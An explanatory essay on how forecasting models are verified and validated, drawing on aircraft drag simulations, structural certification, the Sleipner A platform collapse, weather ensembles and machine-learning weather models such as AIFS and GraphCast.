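# Validating forecasts: physical simulations, models of adaptive systems, and predictions about AI

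## What it means to validate a forecasting model

A forecasting model is a set of equations, or a program that solves them, that uses measurements of a system to predict what the system will do later. Aircraft designers use such models to estimate how a wing will behave before anyone builds it, weather services run them every day, and central banks use them to project inflation. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now use them to predict how well a larger AI system will perform, when AI will take over some kind of work, or how a system will behave after its release. Validating a model means comparing its output with measurements of the real system. Engineers trust their simulations largely because they have done this. People have long disagreed about whether it can be done for models of human behavior, markets and new technologies.

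In September 2012, Peter J. Denning, a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, ended his *Communications of the ACM* column "Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future" by advising forecasters to validate their models and make sure that the regularities they assume hold in the world they are forecasting. Joseph M. Saur, a reader, wrote back to ask who does the validating. He granted that experts in physics can check the assumptions, calculations and results against what they observe. But he argued that social models rest on assumptions about human behaviour that nobody can measure, so their predictions "can never be more than 'face-validated.'"

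Validating a forecasting model normally means something rather weak. A modelling manual quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Face Validation* (2019) defines face validation as asking whether a simulation seems reasonable, on the surface, to people who know the subject. Öztürk's *Face Validation in Large-Scale Simulation Projects* lists scarce data among the reasons for choosing this method. Saur had a stricter standard. His social modeller can report how often the predictions match real life, but cannot show that the model reached the right answer for the right reason. Counting matches is already a better test than asking for an expert's approval, but Saur worried about how far the results can be relied on. A model that is right for the wrong reason may work well while conditions stay the same, and its record can't be used to tell when it will stop working.

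### Verification, validation and fitting

Verification checks mathematically that a program solves its equations correctly, without comparing its results with the real world. In *Validation*, Roache (2008) divides the verification of computer simulations of flowing air and liquids into two tasks. The first is to show that the code approaches the correct solution as its grid of calculation points becomes finer. The second is to estimate how much error remains on the grid used for a particular problem. A program can pass both checks even if its theory of turbulence is wrong.

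Only validation can show that a theory is worthless, and Roache insists that "no experimental data means no validation." He also wants the uncertainty stated for both the simulation and the measurement. If a simulation gives a pressure of 102 ± 3 units and the instrument reads 100 ± 4, the difference of 2 is within the uncertainties, so it isn't evidence of a fault in the model. But it doesn't show that the model is accurate to 2% either.

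Fitting means choosing a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in its equations) so that its output matches known data. Many engineers and earth scientists call this calibration, but forecasters use that word for the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, which is the sense to keep in mind. Fitting is often necessary, but it is a weak test of the model. Roache describes a modeller who tunes parameters until the simulation reproduces a measured pressure, then claims success because the "prediction" agrees with the same experiment.

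The remedy is an out-of-sample test, which scores the model on data that played no part in building it. Keeping those data separate can be difficult. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes how some hydrologists split their records in two, fit the model to one part and compare its output with the other. The match is typically poor, so they adjust the parameters again. They have then used the held-back data to fit the model, so those data can no longer provide an out-of-sample test.

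A backtest runs a model on past data as if the later outcomes were unknown. For example, an economist in 2026 might give a model only data through 2015 and score its forecasts for the following decade. Backtesting is quick and needs few resources, and for subjects that change slowly it may be the only test a researcher can complete within a career. But the economist already knows how that decade went, and this knowledge can influence the choice of equations even if no later data enters the model. Backtesting twenty models and publishing the best is also a kind of fitting, because the choice of model depends on the outcomes it is supposed to forecast.

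A model's tested range is the set of conditions under which someone has compared it with measurements, and extrapolation is any use of the model outside that range. Most engineering design stays inside the tested range. A crash simulation for a new type of car body is partly outside it, and a safety forecast for a nuclear-waste store over thousands of years is almost entirely outside it. Every forecast extrapolates in at least one respect, because nobody has measurements from the future. This is the main difficulty in forecasting many things, but it hardly matters for a steel beam, because steel will bend next year as it bends now.

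### The queueing network

*Forecasting* (Denning, 2025) uses the example of a computer network to distinguish a good model from a good forecast. The network is a mesh of servers. Each job visits a series of them, waits its turn, and leaves when it has finished. A queueing network model computes throughput, the rate at which jobs finish, from the number of jobs in progress at once and, for each server, the average time it spends on a job per visit and the average number of visits a job makes. Engineers can measure all of these inputs, as well as the throughput, on a running network. In extensive tests, the computed throughput has been within 5% of the measured throughput, which most engineers regard as excellent.

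Suppose the owner plans to install new servers, take on a different workload and change the rule for distributing it. The new network doesn't exist yet, so the analyst can't measure it. The analyst can read service times off the hardware specifications, but must estimate the visit counts from the probable effects of the new workload and rule. The 5% figure came from measured parameters, so it doesn't cover the error in projected ones. Denning argues that nobody can know how large that error is until the new network runs.

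For example, suppose each job visits the busiest server 5 times and needs 0.02 seconds per visit. Each job then occupies that server for 0.1 seconds, so the network can finish at most 10 jobs a second, however many are waiting. If jobs in the new workload visit the server 6 times instead, each occupies it for 0.12 seconds, and the maximum falls to about 8.3 jobs a second. A forecast of 10 would then be 20% too high, even though every equation in the model was right.

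According to Denning, any forecast from a validated model assumes that the model will still hold in the later period and that the analyst can project its parameters. The network owner's trouble is in projecting the parameters. Saur objected to the first assumption.

### Where forecast errors come from

A forecast can fail for several reasons, which need different remedies. The equations, parameters, starting state or later inputs may be wrong, or the system may change after the modeller has finished testing.

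A model's equations can also be wrong because they leave something out. Oreskes, in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, points out that a modeller has to omit nearly everything, and may omit something that matters because data or computing power ran short, or because nobody yet suspected it. Adding more detail may not fix this, because each new process brings its own parameters to estimate, and a more realistic model can be harder to test than a crude one.

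Parameters can be wrong even when the equations are sound, as in the network. A forecast can also fail because the starting state is wrong. A ship's navigator who knows the speed and heading exactly can still miss the harbour by being wrong about where the ship was at noon. Errors in later inputs, such as the rainfall a river model needs to forecast a flood, belong in the same category. Finally, the system can change after testing, so that equations and parameters that were right when tested no longer are.

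Which error dominates depends on the kind of system. In a fixed-law system the governing relations don't change. Denning's examples in Communications of the ACM include the motion of planets and the forces in rigid structures, and a forecaster of either can put nearly all the effort into measuring parameters and inputs. In a chaotic system the laws may be just as fixed, but small errors in the starting state grow until they make the forecast useless, which is why weather forecasts lose their value after a number of days. In an adaptive system the parts, such as traders, firms or voters, change their behaviour in response to conditions, policies or predictions. The main danger is that the governing relations will change, and more data from before the change may do little to help. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to using relations estimated under one economic policy to predict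 the effects of another. A forecast can also affect the thing it forecasts, which is called reflexivity. For example, a published warning that a bank will fail can lead its depositors to withdraw their money.

Saur drew his line between physics and society, and it seems to me to fall slightly in the wrong place.

Groundwater follows fixed physical laws, yet forecasts of it have a poor record. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits, studies in which hydrologists compared old forecasts with what had happened since. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. Typically the modellers had misunderstood the system or had failed to foresee a large change in it, such as a shift in climate, and several had fitted their models to records too short to show the range of natural conditions. The queueing model, by contrast, is accurate to within 5% on workloads that people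 generate, as long as somebody measures the workload. Whether the test conditions persist through the forecast period matters more than whether people are involved, although conditions often do change when people are involved.

### Scoring probability forecasts

Where some error is unavoidable, an honest forecaster gives a probability. If a weather service forecasts a 20% chance of rain and it rains, the rain does not make the forecast wrong. A test of probability forecasts therefore has to cover many of them together.

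A forecasting model should, among other things, be calibrated. For a weather service, this means that it rained on about a fifth of the days for which the service announced a 20% chance of rain. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who announces 50% every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones.

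The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards a forecaster for telling wet days from dry ones. For each forecast, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared gap between them:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts. Zero is perfect, and lower is better.

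Over ten days in that town, a forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain on five days, and it rains on four of them. She announces 20% on the other five, and it rains on one. Her forecast leans the right way on eight days, each of which adds 0.2² = 0.04, and the wrong way on two, each of which adds 0.8² = 0.64. The total is 1.60, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.16. The neighbour who always announces 50% scores 0.25. Both are perfectly calibrated over the ten days, but her score is 36% lower. A colleague sorts the days exactly as she does but announces 100% and 0%. His eight correct days add nothing and his two wrong days add 1 each, so he scores 0.20, which is worse than her score only because he is overconfident.

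A model should be compared with a baseline, a simple rule that it has to beat to justify its complexity. For rain, the usual baseline is the long-run frequency. For a quantity, it might be "the same as last year" or "the recent trend continues". Without a baseline, a Brier score of 0.16 means little. Lower scores are better, and in a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, always forecasting a 1% chance of rain would score about 0.01.

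Ten days are too few to judge a forecaster. Even if a forecaster's 80% is exactly right, it will rain on exactly four out of five such days only 41% of the time. Weather services get around this by forecasting every day, but not all forecasters can. Thompson and Smith, in a passage reproduced in *Modelling for Decisions II* (2019), distinguish "weather-like" tasks, where forecasters can repeatedly check a model against outcomes, from "climate-like" tasks, where they cannot and must judge the model by how it performs under different conditions. Forecasting the year in which some technology will arrive is a climate-like task. The forecast will have only one outcome, perhaps decades later, and a single Brier score provides almost no evidence of whether the method was sound.

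### The objection from open systems

Oreskes and colleagues accept that agreement with data is a reason to trust a model, but they deny that it can ever prove the model true, and they want modellers to stop using the words "verified" and "validated". Suppose someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." Finding that person at home the next day does not show that it is raining. Similarly, a true model would produce the observed water levels, but a model that produces them is not necessarily true. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel out and go unnoticed.

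A failed comparison can also be hard to interpret. Oreskes recalls that astronomers tested Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves by looking for a yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars. They found none, and many of them rejected the theory. The Earth does move, but the astronomers had wrongly assumed that the stars were fairly near and that their instruments could detect the shift.

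A modeller could avoid these problems in a closed system, with every component known and independently checked, but natural systems are open. A groundwater model, for example, needs values for how easily water passes through blocks of rock that may be kilometres wide, while the measurements usually come from far smaller samples. On this view, a modeller can confirm a model only to a degree, which increases with the number and variety of successful tests. The three authors add that the same is doubtless true of many economic and artificial intelligence models.

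Engineers can answer that they never claimed their models were true. *Model Verification and Validation Methods* gives the US Department of Defense definition, under which validation concerns how accurately a model represents the real world from the perspective of its intended uses. A queueing model that reduces thousands of different jobs to a few averages is false as a description, but it can still compute throughput to within 5% on networks like those already measured, which is all the network's owner needs.

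Some of the disagreement is therefore about terminology, and engineers do not entirely agree among themselves. Roache would exclude intended use from the definition of validation. In his view, the modeller should report how closely the results agree with experiment, and each project should decide whether that is close enough, since a 5% error may be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. This keeps the measured error independent of the project using the model. But someone still has to specify the use and the accuracy it requires before relying on the model, whether or not that step is called validation.

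Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated this reply. Modellers working on the proposed nuclear-waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had suggested that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in their case compliance with federal regulations. That leaves open whether the regulations are adequate, and who decides. A harder problem remains whatever purpose the modellers choose, because the repository is intended for use far into a future in which geological change is almost certain, and no one can take measurements from that future. The engineers' reply is a good one where people can test a model under conditions the same as, or close to, those in which they mean to use it, but it is much weaker for a forecast that is useful only outside the tested range.

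In 1992, the hydrologists de Marsily, Combes and Goblet made a modest claim for model validation. They did not want certainty and would be satisfied with "engineering confidence". Oreskes and colleagues commended their honesty and expected the public to react very differently to this claim than to being told that a model had been "verified".

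## Aircraft design: simulations checked against physical tests

An aircraft manufacturer has to promise airlines a level of fuel consumption years before the aircraft first flies. Much of that consumption depends on drag, the force with which the air resists the aircraft's motion. Engineers estimate drag by solving the equations of airflow on a computer, a method called computational fluid dynamics (CFD), and by testing scale models in wind tunnels. Few forecasters work with better-understood laws, yet manufacturers still pay for wind tunnels, and later for flight tests and for rigs that bend wings until they break.

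### From conservation laws to a drag figure

A CFD program starts from three conservation laws. Air flowing through a small region neither gains nor loses mass, its momentum changes only when a force acts on it, and its energy changes only through heat and work. No one can solve the equations exactly for the air around a whole aircraft, so the program divides that air into a computational grid of small cells and applies the laws to each one, with whatever leaves a cell entering its neighbour. Once the computed flow has settled, the program adds up the pressure and friction forces over the aircraft's skin and takes the backward part of the total as the drag.

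Engineers divide the drag force by the wing area and by the pressure of the oncoming air to get a drag coefficient, which they state in drag counts of 0.0001 each. An airliner in cruise has about 250 to 300 counts, so one count is less than half a percent of its drag.

The cells introduce an error of their own, because the program has to assume that the flow varies in some simple way inside each of them. Engineers estimate this error by grid refinement, which means running the same case again on finer grids. If h is the spacing between grid points, then on a fine enough grid the computed drag behaves roughly as

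f(h) = f₀ + C × h^p

Here f₀ is the answer without grid error, C is a constant, and p is the method's order of accuracy. *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* gives p = 2 for a second-order flow solver, so halving the grid spacing should cut the error to a quarter. That value assumes a smooth flow without shock waves. A shock usually forms over an airliner's wing in cruise, so engineers have to check the order on their own case.

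Suppose three grids, each with half the spacing of the one before, give 286, 274 and 271 counts. The first refinement changed the answer by 12 counts and the second by 3, so the change shrank by a factor of four, as it should when p is 2. Further halvings would change the answer by about 3/4 of a count, then 3/16, and so on, for a total of 1 count, which puts f₀ at about 270. If the grids had given 286, 274 and 263, the second change would be almost as large as the first, and the engineer could not tell what value the answers were approaching.

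All of this is verification. The grids may converge on 270 counts while the real aircraft has 300.

### Subtracting the measurement

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a procedure for the next step in 2009, in a standard called V&V 20. The engineer subtracts the measured value D from the simulated value S:

E = S − D

E includes the model's own error, which is what the engineer wants to know. It also includes the numerical error, the effect of wrong inputs (the exact angle of the wing, for example) and the error of the measurement. Nobody knows the size of these last three, or they would correct for them. The engineer can only estimate an uncertainty for each and combine them into a validation uncertainty:

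u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The formula adds squares because independent errors partly cancel, so the total is smaller than a plain sum. The model's error probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val. For a simulated pressure of 102 ± 3 and a measured one of 100 ± 4, E is 102 − 100 = 2 and u_val is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the model's error is probably between −3 and +7.

This example uses the drag of 271 counts from the finest grid above, with a numerical uncertainty of 1 count. Suppose the inputs contribute an uncertainty of 2 counts, and the drag measured in the wind tunnel is 265 counts with an uncertainty of 2. Then E is +6 and u_val is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the model seems to overpredict the drag by 3 to 9 counts. An engineer who wants about 95% confidence would double u_val, which widens the range to 0 to 12 counts.

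Now suppose the tunnel is worse, with an uncertainty of 6 counts. u_val rises to 6.4, so the same difference of 6 falls within it. The model is no more accurate than before, but the engineer can no longer detect its error. A statement that simulation and experiment "agree within uncertainty" therefore means little without the size of the uncertainty.

The procedure does not set a maximum error that a model must stay within to pass. *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2022) explains that validation under the standard assesses the model's error without regard to anyone's requirements, which is consistent with Roache's own definition of validation.

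The result also applies only to the conditions tested. ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) calls these conditions validation points and the tested range they form the validation domain. At a different speed or angle, the engineer has to assume that the model's error stays about the same. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, use the term "traveling" for uncertainties that still apply in the model's next use, such as those from its equations or from poorly known parameters. Uncertainty from a badly adjusted balance in one wind tunnel isn't in this group because it comes from the test equipment.

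### The Drag Prediction Workshops

One team's simulation may match a physical test partly by luck, or because the team knew the result beforehand. Since 2001 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has tested simulations more publicly in its Drag Prediction Workshops. Groups from industry, universities and government laboratories compute the flow around the same aircraft shape with their own codes, and the organisers compare the results. According to NASA's *Drag Prediction Workshop Series*, the workshops produced the Common Research Model, a public NASA and Boeing design that resembles a modern airliner. *The CFD Drag Prediction Workshop Series* (Levy, 2013) gives the model's design condition as Mach 0.85, or 85% of the speed of sound, at a lift coefficient of 0.50.

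When the fourth workshop met in 2009, nobody had yet tested this model in a wind tunnel. Participants couldn't adjust their codes to match known results, so the later comparison with wind-tunnel data was an out-of-sample test.

The fifth drag prediction workshop, in 2012, drew 55 contributions from 22 groups (Hartmann and Leicht, 2016, *AR1 Summary*). Vassberg, Mani and colleagues summarised its results for the same model. The organisers supplied a common family of grids, from under a million cells to more than a hundred million, to separate the grid's effect from the code's. The drag results spread less widely than at earlier workshops. Laflin, Feltrop and colleagues summarised the results of the sixth workshop, in 2016, where the spread narrowed again. The codes also predicted the drag added by the engine housings well.

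The codes can agree closely and still be wrong, because most of the groups simplify the equations in the same way and choose from a handful of turbulence models. Only wind tunnel tests can reveal a shared error, and the comparison is fair only if the simulated wing has the same shape as the tested one. A model wing bends and twists in the airstream, but at earlier workshops participants had computed the flow around a wing of fixed shape. For the sixth workshop, the organisers supplied the shape the wing had taken in the tunnel at each angle of attack. The computed pressures came much closer to the measured ones, which showed that part of the earlier mismatch came from the input shape rather than the codes.

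### Why cruise is easier than stall

The air next to an airliner's skin is turbulent, and its smallest eddies are far smaller than any grid cell that is practical for simulating a whole aircraft. Most drag simulations therefore solve averaged equations, which describe the mean flow, not individual eddies. But eddies carry momentum, so the averaged equations contain terms that the conservation laws alone cannot determine. A turbulence model calculates these terms with formulas that contain fitted constants. Researchers chose these constants largely to match simple flows that they could measure well, such as air moving along a flat plate.

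In cruise, the air mostly follows the surface of the wing in a thin layer that resembles those simple flows, so the fitted constants are near their tested range. As the wing tilts towards stall, the layer separates from the surface, large eddies fill the space behind it, and the flow may never become steady. The point of separation has a large effect on lift and drag, and its predicted position depends partly on the fitted terms. The conservation laws still hold exactly, but the predictions depend more on the fitted terms than they do in cruise.

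The workshops have tested the approach to this region by raising the wing's angle until buffet, the shaking that separated flow causes, was likely to begin. Although the codes' cruise results had been converging from one workshop to the next, some simulations at the fifth workshop showed a large pocket of separated air where the wing meets the body, and the wind tunnel showed none. At the sixth, many simulations still predicted that the flow would separate too early, even with the corrected wing shape, and the others differed considerably from one another in the lift they predicted at the same angle.

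The seventh workshop, in 2022, was titled "Expanding the Envelope". One aim of AIAA's *CFD Drag Prediction Workshop VII (DPW-7)* (2024) is to find areas that need more research. The latest workshop NASA lists is the eighth, planned jointly with a workshop on how structures bend in moving air.

### When the law accepts a calculation

US aviation law lets manufacturers rely on structural analysis of an airframe only within a tested range. Section 25.307 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a manufacturer to show that the structure is strong enough in each critical loading condition. The manufacturer may use structural analysis only for the kind of structure "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable." Otherwise it has to run tests.

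The required strength is based on the limit load, the largest load that engineers expect in service. The structure has to carry this load without harmful permanent deformation, and it has to carry the ultimate load, normally 1.5 times the limit load, for at least three seconds without failing. Engineers compute the service loads too, and the same regulations require them to check their methods against flight measurements unless they can show that the methods are reliable. EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* has the same rule for Europe.

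Most structural analysis uses the finite-element method, which divides a wing or fuselage into small elements and computes the forces in each, much as CFD divides the air. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guide *Proof of Structure* (2014) says this method is reliable for complex modern structures only when full-scale tests have validated it. The guide isn't binding, but it describes what the agency has found acceptable. It also says that proof by testing alone is impractical in most cases, so analysis supplies much of the evidence.

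How much testing a manufacturer needs depends on how much a new structure differs from one already tested and on the consequences of a failure. If a heavier version of an aircraft has thicker parts and larger fasteners but the same materials and general layout, the original tests may be enough. If the designer changes the spacing of the ribs inside the wing, the manufacturer may need more tests to support the analysis. A structure with a new material or a new arrangement of parts normally needs its own strength tests up to the ultimate load.

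The Airbus A380 went through such a test in February 2006. The wing first carried its limit load, as AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reported, and the engineers then kept increasing the load towards 1.5 times that limit. The wing broke between the engines at 1.45 to 1.5 times the limit load, according to Aviation Week's *Other News* (2006). If it broke at 1.45, it was 3.3% short of 1.5.

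An error of a few percent in the breaking load of so large a structure would be a very good result for most forecasters, but Airbus had to show that the wing could bear at least 1.5 times the limit load. It had not predicted from its calculations that this wing would fall short. Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's majority shareholder EADS, told FlightGlobal that the company would not repeat the test and might need only minor local reinforcement. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but there was also an argument for it. Under the FAA's later guidance, the need for another test depends on how well the engineers understand the failure and whether the test can validate their analysis. Engineers can learn a good deal about both from a wing that breaks at a known load and place. Regulators certified the aircraft that December.

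### Sleipner A

The builders of the Sleipner A gas platform had no equivalent of the rigs used to test aircraft wings. On 23 August 1991, Norwegian Contractors was lowering the platform's concrete base into a fjord near Stavanger so that the firm could float the deck into place above it. This put the base about 20 metres deeper than it would stand in service, so the first full-scale test of its walls was also the most severe load they were meant to carry. A wall cracked, the pumps could not keep up with the water, and the base sank. Everyone on board escaped. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

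The base was a cluster of 24 concrete cells. The triangular gaps between them, called tricells, were open to the sea at the top, so their walls had to resist the full pressure of the water. The designers' finite-element model underestimated the shear at the ends of these walls, the force that tends to slide one slice of concrete past the next. The shortfall was about 43% according to Wackers (2004) in *Resonating Cultures*, about 45% according to Ramsay (2016), and 47% according to a commentary published with an extract from the investigation by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. The real shear was therefore about 1.75 to 1.9 times the computed value.

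A second mistake kept the designers from noticing the first. They estimated how much shear the wall could bear with a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, which overestimated how much compression strengthened the wall. By this formula the wall would fail under 120 metres of water, but it failed under about 65. Because the estimated load was too low and the estimated strength too high, the software didn't mark the spot as critical, and the designers left out the stirrups there, steel ties that hold a wall together through its thickness. Collins and colleagues calculate that extending the stirrups up from just below the spot would have let the wall resist about 20 metres more water.

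The error in the shear came from the mesh, the structural equivalent of a CFD grid, and not from the laws of mechanics. Wackers, who interviewed the engineers and read the companies' internal reports, traces how it happened. To keep the walls thin, the team filled the sharp corners of each tricell with a triangular element, which shortened the wall between its supports and cut the number of elements across the wall from six to four. Some elements were also skewed, by 13 and 26 degrees, although a handbook the team used reported generally good results up to 45 degrees.

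A hand calculation using elementary mechanics would have exposed the error before any concrete was tested. Water 65 metres deep presses on a wall with about 650 kilonewtons per square metre. If the wall is, for illustration, 4 metres across, each metre of its height carries 2,600 kilonewtons, and half of that, 1,300, has to pass through each end. A program that gives about 700 is therefore too low by nearly half.

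The checkers came close to catching the problem. Veritec, the outside reviewer, expressed concern about long, narrow elements. Two consultants then went through the irregular elements and proposed corrections, some of them in the domes on top of the cells. The team left the irregular elements in the tricell walls because it judged that they would make no difference. One of the consultants had checked Gullfaks C, an earlier platform, and found that its reviewers had approved similar elements, but those were in the domes, not the tricell walls.

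Wackers objects to calling any of this an error. The team broke no rule, its work passed every review, and the company had already delivered eleven platforms of the same type. He argues that the fault became easy to see only after the wall had failed. His argument is a persuasive defence of the engineers but a much weaker one of the method. Sleipner A was the first of these platforms for which Norwegian Contractors took responsibility for the overall structural analysis. The company also chose a different software package from the one used on earlier platforms, so the eleven successes were evidence about somewhat different calculations. Running the tricell analysis again with twice as many elements across the wall would probably have shown the calculated shear still changing, a sign that the grid was too coarse.

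The gas field was losing perhaps $1 million a day, so nobody wanted to wait for corrected software. Engineers designed the replacement with the hand methods used for the first such platforms twenty years earlier, and most of it was built before the new computer results arrived. According to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), Norwegian Contractors also commissioned full-scale trials of eight test sections, which confirmed the cause.

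The firm that had done the detailed design hired Collins and Vecchio, of the University of Toronto, to analyse the failed wall. The first run of their finite-element program put the failure at 62 metres of water, within 5% of the estimated 65, whereas the code formula had put it at 120. They already knew the outcome, so this was a backtest. Both calculations were consistent with Newton's laws, but the program's account of how reinforced concrete cracks and fails came from years of purpose-built laboratory experiments. An engineer deciding whether to trust a finite-element result therefore has to ask how fine the mesh is, where the strength rule comes from, and how closely the structure resembles one that has already been tested to failure.

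## Weather and climate: known physics, uncertain inputs

A weather service can test its models far more often than an aircraft manufacturer can, because it issues forecasts every day and knows within days how they turned out. Its models apply the same conservation laws as a simulation of a wing, also cell by cell. In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed that forecasters work out the present state of the atmosphere and then use the laws of physics to calculate how it would change. Weather centres have done this by computer since the 1960s, according to *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026). Climate modellers apply the same laws over decades. In both fields the basic equations are the best-known part of the forecast, and the inputs are less certain. Weather forecasters know too little about the atmosphere's starting state, and climate modellers don't know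 how much greenhouse gas people will emit.

### Error growth

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reran part of a simulation. He typed in the starting numbers from a printout, which showed three decimal places where the computer had kept six, so they differed from the originals by less than one part in a thousand. The new run used the same program and equations and followed the old one at first, but the difference between them doubled about every four simulated days until the two runs had nothing in common.

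If an error starts at e₀ and doubles every d days, its size after t days is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose a forecast's starting temperatures are wrong by 0.1°C, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast stops being useful once the error reaches 3.2°C. That takes five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Better instruments that halve the starting error would extend this to twelve days. Extending it to twenty days would require a starting error of about 0.003°C, 1/32 of the original.

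This formula puts no limit on how far ahead a forecaster could predict with accurate enough measurements, but Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere does. Errors in small features such as thunderstorms double within hours and then spread to larger ones, so each refinement of the measurements extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error added two days, the next one day, the next half a day and so on, all the halvings together could never add more than four days. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

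### Ensembles

A single run of the model doesn't show how far its error has grown. Weather centres therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting states, all compatible with the observations, and call the set of runs an ensemble. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had 50 such runs in its ensemble in 2022. It now also varies some of the model's uncertain parameters from run to run. If 15 of the 50 runs put tomorrow's temperature in London above 30°C, the ensemble gives a 30% chance of that.

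Forecasters check these probabilities for calibration. They also compare the spread of the runs with the error of their average, since the two should be about the same size. If the real atmosphere behaves like one more member of the ensemble, the observed temperature is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when ranked with the 50 runs, so it should be higher than all of them about 2% of the time.

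ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did not pass all of these checks. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, examined its temperature forecasts over land for 2022. The spread was only 65% to 70% of what it should have been in the first days of the forecast, and about 88% at five days. The runs were too much alike, which made the ensemble overconfident. Three days ahead, record heat occurred 1.48 times as often as the ensemble's probabilities implied. (A record here is a temperature above anything in 1979–2017 for the same place, month and hour.)

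Weather services correct for this fault statistically before they publish. Wessel and colleagues fitted a standard correction to forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and tested it on forecasts from 2022. It improved three-day ensemble forecasts by 14% on the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect applies the Brier score to every possible temperature threshold. But the corrected forecasts now exaggerated the chance of record heat, which occurred only 72% as often as they implied. A correction that works well on ordinary days can still be wrong in the extremes, where there are few cases to fit it to.

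### The forecasting record

Meteorologists call the comparison of forecasts with outcomes "verification", although for engineering models the same comparison is called validation. In 2015, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet described the improvement in weather forecasts as a "quiet revolution". Ben-Bouallègue estimates that forecasts have gained about one day of lead time per decade over the past 30 years, so a five-day forecast is about as accurate as a four-day forecast was ten years earlier. If errors double every two days, a forecasting centre could gain that extra day by cutting its starting error by 29%, though in practice better models and faster computers have also contributed.

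Some years are easier to forecast than others, so a rising score doesn't by itself show that the model has improved. ECMWF therefore compares its current forecasts with a baseline: forecasts from the fixed version of the model used to produce ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather. An easy year helps both, so the gap between them shows what the newer model has added.

ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model in November 2024. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that this improved the model's ensemble scores for the upper air more than any other single upgrade since 2011. Large errors in temperature and wind near the ground became about 10% less frequent in the northern extratropics, the region north of the tropics. Rain forecasts improved by only 0.5% to 1%.

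The gains shrink as the forecasts approach Lorenz's limit. Outside the tropics, forecast skill for the second week is still rising, but the trend for weeks three and four is only marginally significant. ECMWF's seasonal forecasts draw on slow changes in ocean temperature and do not predict particular days. They showed some skill over the northern hemisphere in 2025, but they did not predict a cold winter in North America.

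### Forecasting without the equations

In February 2025 ECMWF began running a machine-learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside the physics-based one. Its developers trained it on decades of past weather, adjusting millions of parameters until it could predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its state at one moment. They did not program the laws of motion into it. An ensemble version followed in July 2025.

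Haiden and Chevallier report that the AIFS's errors several days ahead are typically 5% to 15% smaller than those of the physics-based model. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, which is equivalent to gaining half a day to a day of lead time. Gains of that size have historically taken five to ten years. The AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but it underestimates their intensity, and its intensity errors are generally larger than the physics-based model's. In October 2025, ECMWF's technical advisory committee noted that the AIFS and similar models had lost a little skill over the previous twelve months.

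This is strong evidence that a forecasting model can be trustworthy without explicit physical laws. The case for trusting the AIFS rests on its scores for weather it was not trained on, and new scores are added every day. However, most learned models, including the AIFS, still take their starting state from a system built around a physics-based model, and they train on reconstructions of past weather made with such a system.

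Good scores can also hide a kind of error that physics-based models rarely make. Ben-Bouallègue of ECMWF warns of "hallucinations", weather features that are statistically plausible but obviously wrong to someone who understands the phenomenon. He proposes checking forecasts from machine-learning models against physical law as well as observations. Researchers still debate how to quantify that check.

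### Record-breaking weather

A learned model gets its rules from past weather, so weather outside that past is the natural test of its limits. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds in the ERA5 data for 1979–2017, separately for each calendar month and land grid cell. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells over many days, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

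They tested three learned models, GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai, against HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three beat it on wind. On record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors than any of them at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft limit near that record. They also tended to go wrong on the same events, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a forecast is right, as it is among airflow codes that share a turbulence model.

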